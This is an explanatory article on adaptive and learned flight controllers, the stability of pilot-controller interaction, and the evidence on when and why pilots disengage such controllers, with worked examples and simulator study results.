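# When pilots switch off a learned flight controller

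## Flight control laws, learned controllers and what switching off does

A flight control law is the rule a flight control computer uses to turn the pilot's inputs and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Engineers usually settle this rule before the aircraft flies. Since the 1960s, when the X-15 research aircraft flew with gains that adjusted themselves, a small number of experimental aircraft have carried learned controllers instead. Some change their own parameters in flight, and others run a policy that machine learning produced beforehand. A pilot can normally switch such a controller off. When and why pilots do so depends partly on control engineering and partly on workload and trust.

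NASA's NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter, flew with a neural network in its control system between 2006 and 2008. Suppose the test team has locked the left half of its horizontal tail to imitate a jammed surface. When the pilot pulls the stick back to raise the nose, only the right half of the tail moves, so the aircraft also rolls. The network starts to add corrections, which change the roll again while the pilot is already countering it. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that results with this sort of surface fault ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional pilot-induced oscillations (PIO) in roll, a rocking motion that the pilot's own corrections keep going. The pilot engaged the network through a cockpit display (described by Larson, Burken and colleagues in *Implementation of an Adaptive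 Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*). The pilot could also switch the network off, which removed all its corrections, including any that were helping.

### From the stick to the control surface

In an aircraft with mechanical controls, cables or rods connect the stick to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors measure the pilot's stick input, a computer calculates a position for each surface, and actuators move the surface there. The stick can then command a motion, such as a roll of 20 degrees per second, instead of a surface angle, and the computer moves the ailerons as far as needed to produce it.

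Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues, in *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies*, write the generic law as u = Kₓx + Kᵣr, where x is the measured motion of the aircraft, r is the pilot's demand, u is the command to the surfaces and the K terms are gains. The feedback gain, Kₓ, sets how much surface movement the computer commands for each unit of measured motion. The aircraft feels sluggish if this gain is too low, while too high a gain lets small delays in the actuators and sensors turn corrections into oscillation.

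No single set of gains suits every flight condition, because a given aileron angle produces far more rolling force at high speed than at low speed. Engineers traditionally handle this with gain scheduling. They divide the flight envelope into a grid of conditions, tune the gains at each point with linear methods, and store the results for the computer to look up. A classical control law is one whose structure and gains, or schedule of gains, are fixed before flight. It works less well when the aircraft no longer matches the model used to tune the gains. Campbell and colleagues give this mismatch, after damage or failure, as the reason for adding adaptation.

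Many modern designs also contain a reference model, an equation for the response the designers want the pilot to feel. For roll it can be as simple as "approach the demanded rate smoothly, covering about two thirds of the gap in half a second". Larson and colleagues explain that on the NF-15B, the pilot's commands passed through reference models that produced rates and accelerations with a chosen frequency and damping. A calculation called dynamic inversion then worked backwards through a model of the aircraft to find the surface deflections that would produce those accelerations, and feedback corrected the inversion's errors. When all this works, the pilot feels the reference model's response and hardly notices the airframe's own, so the first thing the pilot notices is a departure from the reference model.

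### Controllers that adapt in flight

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during flight to reduce the error it measures, which is the gap e between the reference model's motion and the aircraft's. In the plainest version, each adjustable weight w follows the rule

Δw = γ · x · e

The weight changes by the learning rate times the input times the tracking error. If the aircraft rolls too slowly in response to a positive demand, the weight grows and the next command is larger. The weight does not change if either the error or the input is zero. Without input, even a wrong weight goes uncorrected, so the controller can improve its roll response only while the aircraft is rolling.

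In an invented example, an aircraft's roll rate p follows ṗ = −2p + b·w·r, where r is the demanded roll rate and w is the weight that multiplies the demand on its way to the ailerons. With healthy ailerons, b is 2 and a weight of 1 gives exactly the rate the pilot demands. This healthy aircraft is the reference model. The ailerons then lose half their effect, so b falls to 1, and the pilot demands 20 degrees per second and holds the stick still. The computer updates every quarter of a second, with γ = 0.003. Each new roll rate is half the old one plus 5w, while the reference model's is half its old one plus 10.

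| Time (s) | Reference model (deg/s) | Aircraft without learning (deg/s) | Aircraft with learning (deg/s) | Tracking error with learning (deg/s) | Weight after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.50 | 15.00 | 7.50 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 1.66 |
| 0.75 | 17.50 | 8.75 | 12.80 | 4.70 | 1.94 |
| 1.00 | 18.75 | 9.38 | 16.11 | 2.64 | 2.10 |
| 1.25 | 19.38 | 9.69 | 18.56 | 0.82 | 2.15 |
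| 1.50 | 19.69 | 9.84 | 20.03 | −0.34 | 2.13 |

At the first update the error is 5, so the weight rises by 0.003 × 20 × 5 = 0.3. After 1.5 seconds the aircraft has reached the demanded rate, and the weight is close to 2, the value that exactly makes up for the lost aileron power. Without learning, the rate would settle at 10.

This success is awkward for the pilot because the same stick position now has twice the effect. A pilot who pushes the stick further because the response is weak in the first half second will soon have far too much roll, and the next roll will begin more sharply than the last one.

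Switching off at 1.5 seconds returns the weight to 1. With the stick still held in place, the roll rate drops from 20 to 15 degrees per second at the next step and to 12.5 at the one after. This drop is a disengagement transient, a sudden motion caused by the change of controller itself. A pilot who found the roll response poor would have wanted the opposite.

The learning rate matters just as much. With γ at 0.04, the same aircraft reaches 5 degrees per second, then 27.5, then 11.25 in the opposite direction, and the swings keep growing. Stability also depends on r, the rate the pilot demands. Learning in this example is stable only while γr² is below 12, so even the modest learning rate in the table would produce growing swings if the pilot demanded more than about 63 degrees per second. The coarse time step exaggerates this effect, but the effect is real, and designers often scale the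 input to limit it. Emami and colleagues warn more generally that aggressive learning amounts to high-gain control, which can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that the design model leaves out.

Real controllers use a fuller version of the rule. In the form Campbell and colleagues give, the weights change at a rate of −Γβ(x)eᵀPB. Γ holds the learning rates, β(x) is a list of inputs built from the aircraft's motion and the pilot's demand, and PB converts the error in motion, e, into a correction at the right surface. The minus sign is there because their law subtracts the adaptive term. The matrix P comes from a stability proof, which shows that the tracking error ends up within some neighbourhood of zero but not that it reaches zero. The proof puts no limit on the weights, which can drift or suddenly grow unless the designers bound them separately. It also doesn't cover how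 the aircraft feels to fly before the error settles. Larson and colleagues say that in a piloted aircraft the network must adapt fast enough to help when the aircraft is damaged, but without learning transients that get in the pilot's way.

Engineers distinguish direct adaptation, in which the learned part produces the command, from indirect adaptation, in which it estimates how the aircraft now behaves and a separate calculation derives the command. An indirect controller can reverse its commands if the estimate is wrong. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe trials on a Cessna Citation II research aircraft in 2022 and 2023. The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft and estimated one during the first 20 to 25 seconds. Five of the 21 trials missed the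 design specifications, and in one of those five the estimated model and the controller's commands both had the wrong sign. The computer generated the pitch and roll demands in these trials, so they don't show how a pilot would have reacted with a hand on the controls.

### Agents trained before flight

The Citation II controller used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its actions using a reward or cost signal. It learned in flight, so it still counts as an adaptive controller. A pre-trained agent instead learns before take-off, generally over many simulated flights, and flies with its weights frozen, so the same sensor readings produce the same command each time. A pilot can get used to that more easily than to a controller whose weights keep changing. The agent can still surprise the pilot in flight conditions that its training covered thinly or not at all, where nobody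 specified in advance what it should do.

How much of this the pilot feels depends on which control loop the agent is in. Flight control has an inner loop, which moves the surfaces many times a second to hold a rate or an attitude, and outer loops, which set the rate, attitude or path to hold. An agent that replaces the inner loop determines how quickly a roll starts, how well it stops and how the aircraft responds to a gust. The pilot feels anything odd through the stick and the seat within a fraction of a second, often before being able to name it. Switching off such an agent changes how the aircraft handles just as the pilot takes over.

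An agent that only sends manoeuvre commands leaves the classical inner loop in place. The aircraft banks as it always has, but the decision to bank at all, or to bank left, may look strange. To judge the purpose of the manoeuvre, the pilot needs the instruments and the view outside, and probably more time. Taking over should be gentler, because the control law the pilot already knows has been flying the aircraft throughout.

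Recent simulation studies have trained agents for different tasks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains one to keep a small unmanned aircraft on a path, and leaves flight tests to future work. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a trained policy for spin recovery with a safety layer of sliding-mode control, a classical nonlinear method. The paper tests the combined controller in 1,000 simulated runs that randomize the starting conditions but do not vary the aerodynamic model or the disturbances. The runs therefore provide little evidence about the cases in which a pilot would most want to know whether to intervene.

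### What the pilot has after switching off

Switching off a learned controller can mean several things. The most comfortable is reverting to a baseline controller, the trusted control law that flies the aircraft when the learned one is out. On the NF-15B this was the aircraft's conventional set of laws. The handover still needs care. Larson and colleagues report that the pilot set limits for any disengagement transient of 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically from trimmed flight. A baseline controller also works well only if it suits the aircraft's current condition. If a surface has jammed, the pilot gets back a familiar law on an aircraft that now responds differently, much like the invented aircraft with half its aileron power.

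A degraded law is a classical law without some of its functions. Airbus fly-by-wire airliners, for example, drop from "normal law" to "alternate law" after certain failures and lose some of their automatic protections against stalling or overspeeding. The aircraft still responds to the stick much as before, so a pilot can easily forget which protections are gone.

Under direct control, stick position sets surface position, with little or no feedback to smooth the result. The pilot feels the bare airframe's response, which sharpens with speed. In some research aircraft the connection is mechanical. The Citation II has an ordinary yoke and pedals connected to the surfaces, and *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes its fly-by-wire system as an experimental addition. When that system is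 disengaged, the pilots have the controls the aircraft was designed to fly with. Pilots would be far worse off making the same switch in a fighter that is unstable without its computers.

So the pilot is comparing two aircraft but has recent experience of only one. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist Rushby considers a design that uses classical control on an intact aircraft and adaptive control on a damaged one. He writes of the switch between them that "pilots would never use a manual one", though this is an opinion and he gives no measurements. He is also discussing a switch that turns the learned controller on. Pilots may well find it easier to decide to turn one off, since that takes them back to something they know.

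### Ratings, workload and trust

Test pilots rate how an aircraft handles on the Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. The pilot flies a defined task, such as holding a position behind another aircraft, and then uses a decision tree to judge whether the aircraft is controllable, whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1 (best) to 10 (control will be lost), and engineers group the ratings into levels. At Level 1 (ratings 1 to 3), the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. At Level 2 (4 to 6), the pilot can do the task but has to compensate for deficiencies. At Level 3 (7 to 9), the pilot can keep control but cannot do the task adequately with a tolerable workload.

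The PIO rating scale runs from 1 to 6. At 1, the pilot finds no tendency towards unwanted motion. At 2 and 3, unwanted motions appear, but the pilot can suppress them by technique or by performing the task less well. At 4, oscillations develop under tight control, and the pilot must back off or abandon the task to recover. At 5 and 6, the oscillations grow, and the pilot has to release or freeze the stick. At 6, a disturbance or normal control is enough to set them off. Of the usual measures, this scale comes closest to describing switching off, because its upper half describes a pilot giving up normal control. But it records only the need to let go of the stick, which is a separate action from disengaging the controller.

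Workload is the share of a person's limited capacity that a task takes up. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The pilot rates each from 0 to 100, and the researchers average the six ratings, sometimes weighting them by how much each mattered to the task. Because the pilot fills in the questionnaire after the run, a brief spike in workload in the two seconds before a disengagement may barely affect the score.

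Trust is a pilot's willingness to rely on the controller when the pilot has something to lose if it fails. Questionnaires can measure trust but not reliance, which is behaviour, and the two often differ. A pilot may distrust a learned controller but keep it engaged because the damaged aircraft flies worse without it, and another may trust it completely but switch it off because the test card requires it. Workload can increase or decrease reliance, since an overloaded pilot has more use for the controller's help but less attention to spare for monitoring it. Trust and workload ratings don't record the decision to switch off, so readers of a study that reports only ratings have to infer it.

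### Where learned controllers stand in late 2026

*Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez, 2026) is the most thorough recent simulation of a learned controller on a business jet, but it involved no pilots. The system controls the pitch rate of a Cessna Citation X. A baseline controller with one set of fixed gains provides stability, an estimator updates a local model of the aircraft as it flies, and a neural network, starting from zero weights, compensates for the estimator's errors. The system used the same settings, with no gain schedule, in all 64 simulated cruise conditions, which ranged from 5,000 to 40,000 feet and from 170 to 330 knots.

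The reference model overshot a step demand by 21 percent, and the aircraft overshot by 6 to 28 percent across the conditions. The aircraft settled in 1 to 1.85 seconds, compared with 1.22 for the model. The controller also tolerated a simulated loss of half the elevator's effectiveness, the same size of fault as in the roll example. Higher network gains and learning rates improved adaptation in calm air, but setting them too high could make the controller diverge in gusts and turbulence.

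Andrianantara and colleagues conclude that the aircraft meets Level 1 throughout. They calculated the level from the damping, frequency and related quantities that a United States military standard specifies, and no pilot gave a rating. They say that a full assessment of handling needs pilots in the loop, and they leave it to later work in their flight simulator. The calculation cannot show whether a pilot would notice or mind the difference between 6 and 28 percent overshoot.

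Learned controllers have flown on piloted aircraft in research programmes. In 2024 Konatala and colleagues wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration, the United States regulator, had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace. The obstacles they list include undefined specifications, the difficulty of proving stability and a lack of effective monitoring tools. They add that the European regulator's guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people but excludes more autonomous ones such as theirs. Two years later Andrianantara and colleagues still present certification as a goal. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, AI has yet to move beyond decision support, and manufacturers must show that it meets the standards for flight-critical systems before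 it can. Evidence on how pilots treat learned controllers therefore comes mainly from test pilots and simulator volunteers, who know that the controller is experimental and, in flight tests, usually have a trusted one to fall back on.

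## What theory says about noticing a departure and deciding to switch off

Before switching off a learned controller, a pilot has to notice that the aircraft is responding differently and then decide that the controller is to blame. Control engineers have studied how pilots notice such changes for more than half a century, mostly by modeling the pilot as a component in a feedback loop. There is much less theory about the decision, although a short calculation of expected losses explains much of it.

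### How far a response can stray before a pilot notices

Imagine a pilot who watches the gap between a target pitch angle and the actual one, and moves the stick to close it. The crossover model, which Duane McRuer and other American engineers developed in the 1960s, describes the pilot and the aircraft together as

L(jω) = ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

L is the aircraft's motion divided by the error the pilot sees, ω is the frequency of the motion, and τ is a delay of a few tenths of a second for seeing, thinking and moving. At the crossover frequency, ω_c, the motion is as large as the error. Pilots correct errors that change more slowly than this well and can do little about faster ones. In *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach* (2018), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lu gives a crossover frequency of 2 to 5 radians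 per second (rad/s) in most cases. At 3 rad/s, a full cycle takes about two seconds.

The formula contains nothing about the particular aircraft, because pilots adapt until they and the aircraft together behave as it describes. If the stick commands a pitch rate, the pilot can simply move it in proportion to the error. If it commands an acceleration, doing that causes oscillation, so the pilot must also respond to how fast the error is changing, which engineers call "lead". *Assessment of Maximum Unnoticeable Added Lag-Lead or Lead-Lag Dynamics* (Butijn, Lu and colleagues, 2019) associates lead with higher workload. So the pilot has to work harder when a controller makes the aircraft more sluggish, perhaps before being able to say what has changed.

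Engineers use envelopes of maximum unnoticeable added dynamics to estimate how much stronger, weaker, earlier or later an aircraft's response can become at each frequency before pilots notice. Wood and Hodgkinson published the first envelopes in 1980, using flight data from the previous decade. Lu explains that pilots had flown pitch-tracking tasks on instruments in the NT-33, a research aircraft whose handling engineers could alter in flight by adding filters to its response. The engineers plotted the strongest filters that left the pilots' Cooper-Harper ratings unchanged and drew smooth curves around them. The envelope is narrowest between 1 and 10 rad/s, around the crossover frequency, and widens on either side.

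"Unnoticeable" is too strong a word here, since a pilot can feel a difference and still give the same rating. Lu adds that ratings vary a lot between people, that a yes-or-no boundary doesn't show how much the flying changes, and that the flight tests are hard to repeat for another aircraft. A later simulator study by Mitchell and colleagues, using helicopter dynamics, also suggested that the envelope depends on the aircraft, because a sluggish one smooths out more of what a filter adds.

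The Delft group therefore measured pilots' behaviour instead of their opinions. Lu simulated a pilot model flying 505 variants of a Cessna Citation's pitch response and recorded how much each variant changed tracking accuracy, stick activity and the modelled pilot's gain and lead. The combined boundaries again have an hourglass shape and are narrowest at 3 rad/s. Experiments with people at 1, 3 and 7 rad/s tuned the simulation, but the final check of the boundaries covered only 1 rad/s, so it did not test their narrowest part. Lu also found that a given filter changed people's flying by similar proportions on sluggish and responsive aircraft. This seems to conflict with Mitchell's result, though Mitchell's pilots were judging handling and Lu was measuring control behaviour.

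Butijn and colleagues then tested filters on both sides of the 1980 envelope. Even some filters inside it led people to change their gain and lead by statistically significant amounts. Pilots can evidently adapt to a change in the aircraft that counts as unnoticeable. If a learned controller alters the response slowly, the pilot's technique may shift with it, and the baseline controller may then feel strange after a disengagement even though it hasn't changed.

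In the same experiment, added lag was more noticeable than added lead. In the group's simulations, where the modelled pilot did not adapt, the largest added lag made tracking 22 percent worse and raised stick effort by 14 percent. The matching lead improved tracking by 16 percent and cut effort by 9 percent. This suggests that pilots will be slower to notice a controller that makes the aircraft too responsive than one that makes it sluggish, at least until a demanding task reveals the problem.

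People may not be able to report any of this reliably. In *Manual Control Adaptation to Variations in Short-Period Natural Frequency and Damping* (2019), Fasiello, Lu and colleagues had 15 participants, three of them licensed pilots, fly 15 versions of the Citation's pitch response. After several 90-second runs with one version, each participant flew the standard aircraft again and rated the difference from 0 to 3. The ratings were inconsistent, but overall they correlated with measured changes in control behaviour, which also correlated with the 1980 envelope. Lu collected similar ratings and found them too unreliable to use.

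These participants knew that a change was coming and could compare it with the standard aircraft a minute later, whereas a pilot with a learned controller has only a memory of how the aircraft used to respond. An adaptive controller also has no single frequency response to plot against an envelope, because its behaviour depends on the pilot's recent inputs. An engineer can freeze the weights and plot the response, but it may have changed a few rolls later.

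### Two controllers correcting one aircraft

The pilot compares the aircraft's motion with a target, such as a bank angle, while an adaptive controller compares it with the reference model. Weak ailerons increase both errors, so the pilot and the controller both apply more correction for the same shortfall.

The crossover model shows how this can go wrong. A feedback loop's phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that it can tolerate before corrections arrive so late that they feed the oscillation. For the crossover model it is

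phase margin = 90° − 57.3° · ω_c · τ

With a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s and a total delay of 0.3 seconds (both invented), the phase margin is about 38 degrees. Every extra tenth of a second of delay removes 17 degrees, wherever in the loop it arises, so an extra 0.22 seconds removes the whole margin.

If the ailerons lose half their effect, as in the earlier roll example, the crossover frequency falls to 1.5 rad/s, and the pilot doubles the stick inputs to bring it back to 3. Meanwhile, the controller learns to double the aileron movement. Once both corrections are in place, the crossover frequency is 6 rad/s, the phase margin is minus 13 degrees, and a small wobble in bank angle doubles in size about every two seconds.

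Either the pilot's doubled stick inputs or the controller's correction would have been right for the weakened ailerons without the other. The pilot can stop the oscillation by halving the inputs or letting go of the stick. Switching the controller off also stops it, because the pilot's doubled inputs are then the only correction. A pilot who tries the switch first will see the oscillation stop at once and will naturally blame the controller, although it was working as its designers intended.

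Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, in *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures* (2018), derive the conditions under which such a combination stays stable. They assume a linear pilot with a constant reaction delay who flies an aircraft with an adaptive controller of the kind already described. They first prove that the tracking error e and the errors in the weights stay bounded whatever the pilot does. That sounds reassuring, but the aircraft's motion is

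x = e + x_r

where x_r is the motion of the reference model. The pilot's commands drive the reference model. A pilot who overcorrects can make it swing ever more widely, and the aircraft will follow. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020) makes the same point about a flexible four-rotor aircraft.

Stability then depends on the loop formed by the pilot and the reference model. Its characteristic equation is

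det(sI − A₀ − A_τ e^(−τs)) = 0

and every root must have a negative real part. The matrices A₀ and A_τ contain only properties of the pilot and the reference model. The learning rate and the size of the damage do not appear. One practical consequence is that a runtime monitor that looks only at the tracking error could miss this kind of oscillation, since the aircraft can follow a swinging reference model quite closely.

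Yucelen and colleagues apply the theory to the pitch motion of a Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet. With one reference model, the system is stable when the pilot's delay is 0.2 seconds and unstable when it is 0.5. At a delay of 0.5 seconds, the system is stable with a pilot gain of 4 but not with a gain of 5. For the system to be stable at any delay, the gain must be below 1, which means the pilot commands less than one degree of correction for each degree of steady pitch error. This is a necessary condition for an extreme case, and pilots with ordinary delays can safely use higher gains.

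The choice of reference model also affects stability, but a gentler model doesn't always make the system more stable. Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues vary how heavily the design calculation penalizes elevator movement in a shorter conference paper, *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions* (2017). A heavier penalty generally gives a gentler reference model. With a pilot delay below 0.386 seconds, the system is stable with every penalty they try. Between 0.386 and 0.551 seconds, it is stable with light and heavy penalties but unstable with some in between. Above 0.551 seconds, it is stable only with the heavier penalties. A designer who gradually softened the response to please a slow-reacting pilot could therefore pass through an unstable region.

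The proof assumes that the inner loop, in which the controller learns, has no delay, so it does not cover the swings that fast learning caused in the earlier roll example. It also assumes that the actuators have no limits. In another 747 simulation, doubling the uncertainty the controller had to cancel left the tracking much the same but required larger control signals. On a real aircraft, those signals could exceed the actuators' limits, and the size of the damage would then affect stability after all.

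### Pilots who adapt too

The pilot in this analysis has a constant gain, but real pilots don't. The control engineer Ronald Hess proposed a model in which the pilot changes technique when something seems wrong. Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations*, rebuilt this model and compared it with recordings of ten people.

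Hess's pilot has a desired rate of motion in mind and compares its size with that of the actual rate. The model squares the difference, keeps its sign and smooths it to give a signal x. It decides that the aircraft has changed when

√|x| ≥ 3 × the usual (root-mean-square) value of √|x|

and then raises the pilot's gains in proportion to the excess. The smoothing filter delays a steady change by about 1.3 seconds, so even this idealized pilot takes a while to react. In Hess's original version a timing rule also prevented any detection before the aircraft really changed, which rules out false alarms by construction. Jakimovska and colleagues removed that rule and added a reaction delay.

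In the recordings, the stick switched from commanding a rate to commanding an acceleration, which is harder to fly, or the other way round. The model could be tuned to react to the harder change only for participants whose crossover frequency before the change was above 0.9 rad/s. It did not react when the change made the task easier, because tracking got no worse. This matches the Delft finding that people notice lead less than lag. The results also suggest that a pilot flying gently in cruise could miss a change that would be obvious while following another aircraft closely.

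*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) instead models the pilot with the same kind of learning rule that an adaptive controller uses. It reports that the model's responses were similar to those of human operators in experiments.

Putting an adaptive pilot and an adaptive controller in one loop is harder because each is adapting to something the other keeps changing. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (Habboush and Yildiz, 2022) does this with two nested learning loops. The inner loop makes the aircraft follow its reference model. In the outer loop, the pilot adjusts until the aircraft and pilot together follow the crossover model.

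Habboush and Yildiz assume that the pilot is well trained and knows how the undamaged aircraft and its controller behave, as well as the length of their own reaction delay. The pilot does not know what has changed in the aircraft, but predicts its motion one reaction delay ahead using estimates that improve with experience. They prove that, even with limits on the stick, the errors stay bounded and settle into a limited region if the delay is below some maximum. The theorem guarantees that such a maximum exists, but does not show that a startled pilot in a damaged aircraft would be under it.

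These models are poorly suited to predicting disengagements because the modelled pilot cannot switch anything off. The pilot can only push harder or more gently, or anticipate more. Predictions of growing oscillations therefore assume that the pilot keeps flying the same way throughout, when a real pilot would probably let go or switch something off.

### A faulty controller or a damaged aircraft

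Suppose the aircraft rolls when the pilot pulls the stick back, as in the earlier NF-15B example. The controller's weights may be corrupted, or a tail surface may have jammed and a sound controller has just begun to counter it. The two can feel alike through the stick and seat, and in both cases the roll may change from one second to the next as the weights change. Switching off the controller fixes the problem if its weights are corrupted, but if the tail surface is jammed, it removes the correction.

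A simple decision rule starts with the loss from each mistake. Let C1 be the loss from switching off a sound controller and C2 the loss from keeping a faulty one, and assume the two correct choices cause no loss.

| | Controller is faulty | Controller is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 0 | C1 |
| Keep | C2 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the controller is faulty, switching off has an expected cost of (1 − p)C1 and keeping has an expected cost of pC2. Switching off is better when (1 − p)C1 < pC2, which rearranges to

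p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the invented numbers below have no units. On an undamaged aircraft with a good baseline controller, switching off a sound controller loses little, so let C1 be 1 and C2 be 9. The threshold is then 1/10, and the pilot should sometimes switch off even when the controller is probably fine. On a damaged aircraft that the baseline controller handles badly, C1 might be 6 and C2 still 9, which raises the threshold to 6/15, or 0.4.

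The pilot also needs a value for p, the probability of a controller fault. If damage is three times as likely as a controller fault, p starts at 1/4. If the odd roll is equally likely under both explanations, feeling it leaves p at 1/4. This is below the damaged aircraft's threshold of 0.4, so the pilot should keep the controller on. The expected loss is 2.25 for keeping it on and 4.5 for switching it off.

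Then the pilot looks at a display of surface positions, which shows both halves of the tail moving normally. If that reading is four times as likely with a faulty controller as with a damaged tail, the odds of a fault rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 0.57, and the pilot should switch off. A display that helps the pilot tell a faulty controller from a damaged tail can therefore matter more to the decision than the pilot's sensitivity to the motion.

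Even a correct decision to disengage a faulty controller can carry a penalty, because switching it off can produce a transient. If that penalty is T, the threshold becomes C1/(C1 + C2 − T). With T at 3, the damaged aircraft's threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A rough handover therefore gives pilots a reason to tolerate a suspect controller for longer.

Under this rule, a test pilot at a safe height with a trusted baseline controller should switch off on slight suspicion, because C1 is small, perhaps just a lost test run. Frequent disengagements in a test programme would therefore not mean that a pilot with a badly damaged aircraft and a poor fallback would switch off as readily.

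### How long the pilot has

An oscillation may not leave much time to wait for better evidence. For example, a roll oscillation that starts at 1 degree and doubles every 0.8 seconds would reach 2^(t/0.8) degrees after t seconds. The table adds the decision rule, with C1 fixed at 6 and C2 set, again arbitrarily, at twice the size of the swing in degrees.

| Time (s) | Size of swing (degrees) | Cost of keeping a faulty controller (C2) | Probability of a fault above which to switch off |
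|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 1.6 | 4 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 2.4 | 8 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 13.5 | 27 | 0.18 |

A pilot who puts the chance of a fault at 1 in 4 throughout should keep the controller on at first and switch it off after about 2.5 seconds, because the stakes have changed by then, even though the pilot has learned nothing new about the cause.

The pilot also needs time to find and press the switch. If that takes a second, a pilot who wants to stop the swing at 8 degrees must decide by 1.4 seconds, when it is still below 3.5 degrees. At 3 rad/s the aircraft has not yet completed one cycle by then, so the pilot would have to recognize a growing oscillation from only part of a cycle, which is hard. Noticing the swing at half the size would give the pilot only 0.8 seconds more.

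Whether a pilot has time to notice a departure and decide to switch off depends on how fast the motion grows. In the earlier example, where the pilot and the controller had each doubled their corrections, the oscillation doubles in size about every two seconds. It would take more than six seconds to reach 8 degrees, which is enough time to ease off the stick and see whether that helps. Simulator experiments have measured how long people take to detect a change and adapt to it, but those times matter only relative to the growth rate.

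The rule treats switching off as a single choice between two options, but a pilot with enough altitude can first ease off or let go of the stick and learn from the result. The rule also leaves out explanations other than a fault or damage, such as turbulence, a bad sensor or the pilot's own overcontrol. Nobody has the service records needed to estimate p for a learned controller, and a pilot would not do the calculation in two seconds. Training and procedure would have to settle most of the decision before the flight, for example by instructing pilots to let go first and disengage if the motion continues.

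The crossover model also leaves out workload, since it assumes a pilot who attends continuously to one error. A pilot who is also reading a checklist and talking to a controller on the ground will notice a departure later and have less attention for the surface display. That pilot may switch off the learned controller because doing so is the quickest way to have one less thing to think about.

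## Simulator experiments on detection, workload and trust

In a simulator, researchers can change an aircraft's response at a known moment and time how long the person flying takes to notice. They can also repeat the same failure with different controllers, which would be far too dangerous in a real airliner. In nearly all the experiments so far, the experimenters chose which controller was on. They measured how quickly people noticed a change, how hard they worked and how closely they watched the automation, so readers have to infer when a pilot would have switched the controller off.

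### Noticing that the response has changed

A pilot may fly by hand through a learned controller or watch a trained agent fly. In tracking experiments published around 1980, the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people who controlled a system themselves detected changes in its dynamics faster than people who watched an autopilot control it. The usual explanation is that people at the controls can feel when their inputs stop having the usual effect, while people who only watch must rely on the display. If so, a pilot supervising a trained agent will tend to notice trouble later than one who is flying.

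Even people at the controls can take several seconds to notice a change in how an aircraft responds. In *Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series*, Plaetinck, Pool and colleagues (2025) asked eight participants to keep a simulated aircraft's pitch error close to zero with a sidestick. Each flew 24 runs. In 18 of them, the stick changed halfway through from roughly commanding a pitch rate to roughly commanding a pitch acceleration, which is harder to fly. The change took either about a third of a second or about 15 seconds. Participants did not know which runs contained a change, and they pressed a button on the stick when they felt one.

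| Aircraft's response during the run | Runs analysed | Correct reports | Missed changes | Early or false reports | Median delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed suddenly | 72 | 65 | 6 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Changed gradually | 71 | 61 | 6 | 4 | 11.4 |
| Constant, easier to fly | 24 | – | – | 3 | – |
| Constant, harder to fly | 23 | – | – | 12 | – |

Plaetinck and colleagues measured detection delay from the midpoint of the change. A gradual change began about 7 seconds before its midpoint, so the typical participant reported it nearly 19 seconds after it began, when it was almost complete. The four early reports in the gradual runs may also have been real detections, because the researchers counted any press before the midpoint as wrong.

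Some oscillations would grow a lot during a delay of 5.2 seconds. The roll oscillation in the earlier example, which doubles every 0.8 seconds, would grow about 90-fold, and one that doubles every two seconds would grow about sixfold. A pilot would probably notice a swing of that size sooner than the participants noticed their change, which made the aircraft harder to control but did not necessarily make it oscillate. The Delft delay is therefore more relevant to a learned controller that has made the aircraft harder to fly without an obvious sign than to one that has started an oscillation.

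The false reports may matter more for switching off. One participant, who did not realize that a run could end without a button press, made six of the 15 false reports in the constant runs. The other nine all came from the harder aircraft, with which seven people reported a change in 9 of their 20 runs, compared with none of their 21 runs with the easier one. Plaetinck and colleagues suggest that the difficult dynamics confused them. A pilot struggling with turbulence or a damaged aircraft could make the same mistake about a learned controller that has not changed, and disengage it.

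Participants also expected changes, which occurred in three quarters of the runs. A pilot in service might fly for years without seeing one, so would probably be slower to suspect the controller but less likely to raise a false alarm.

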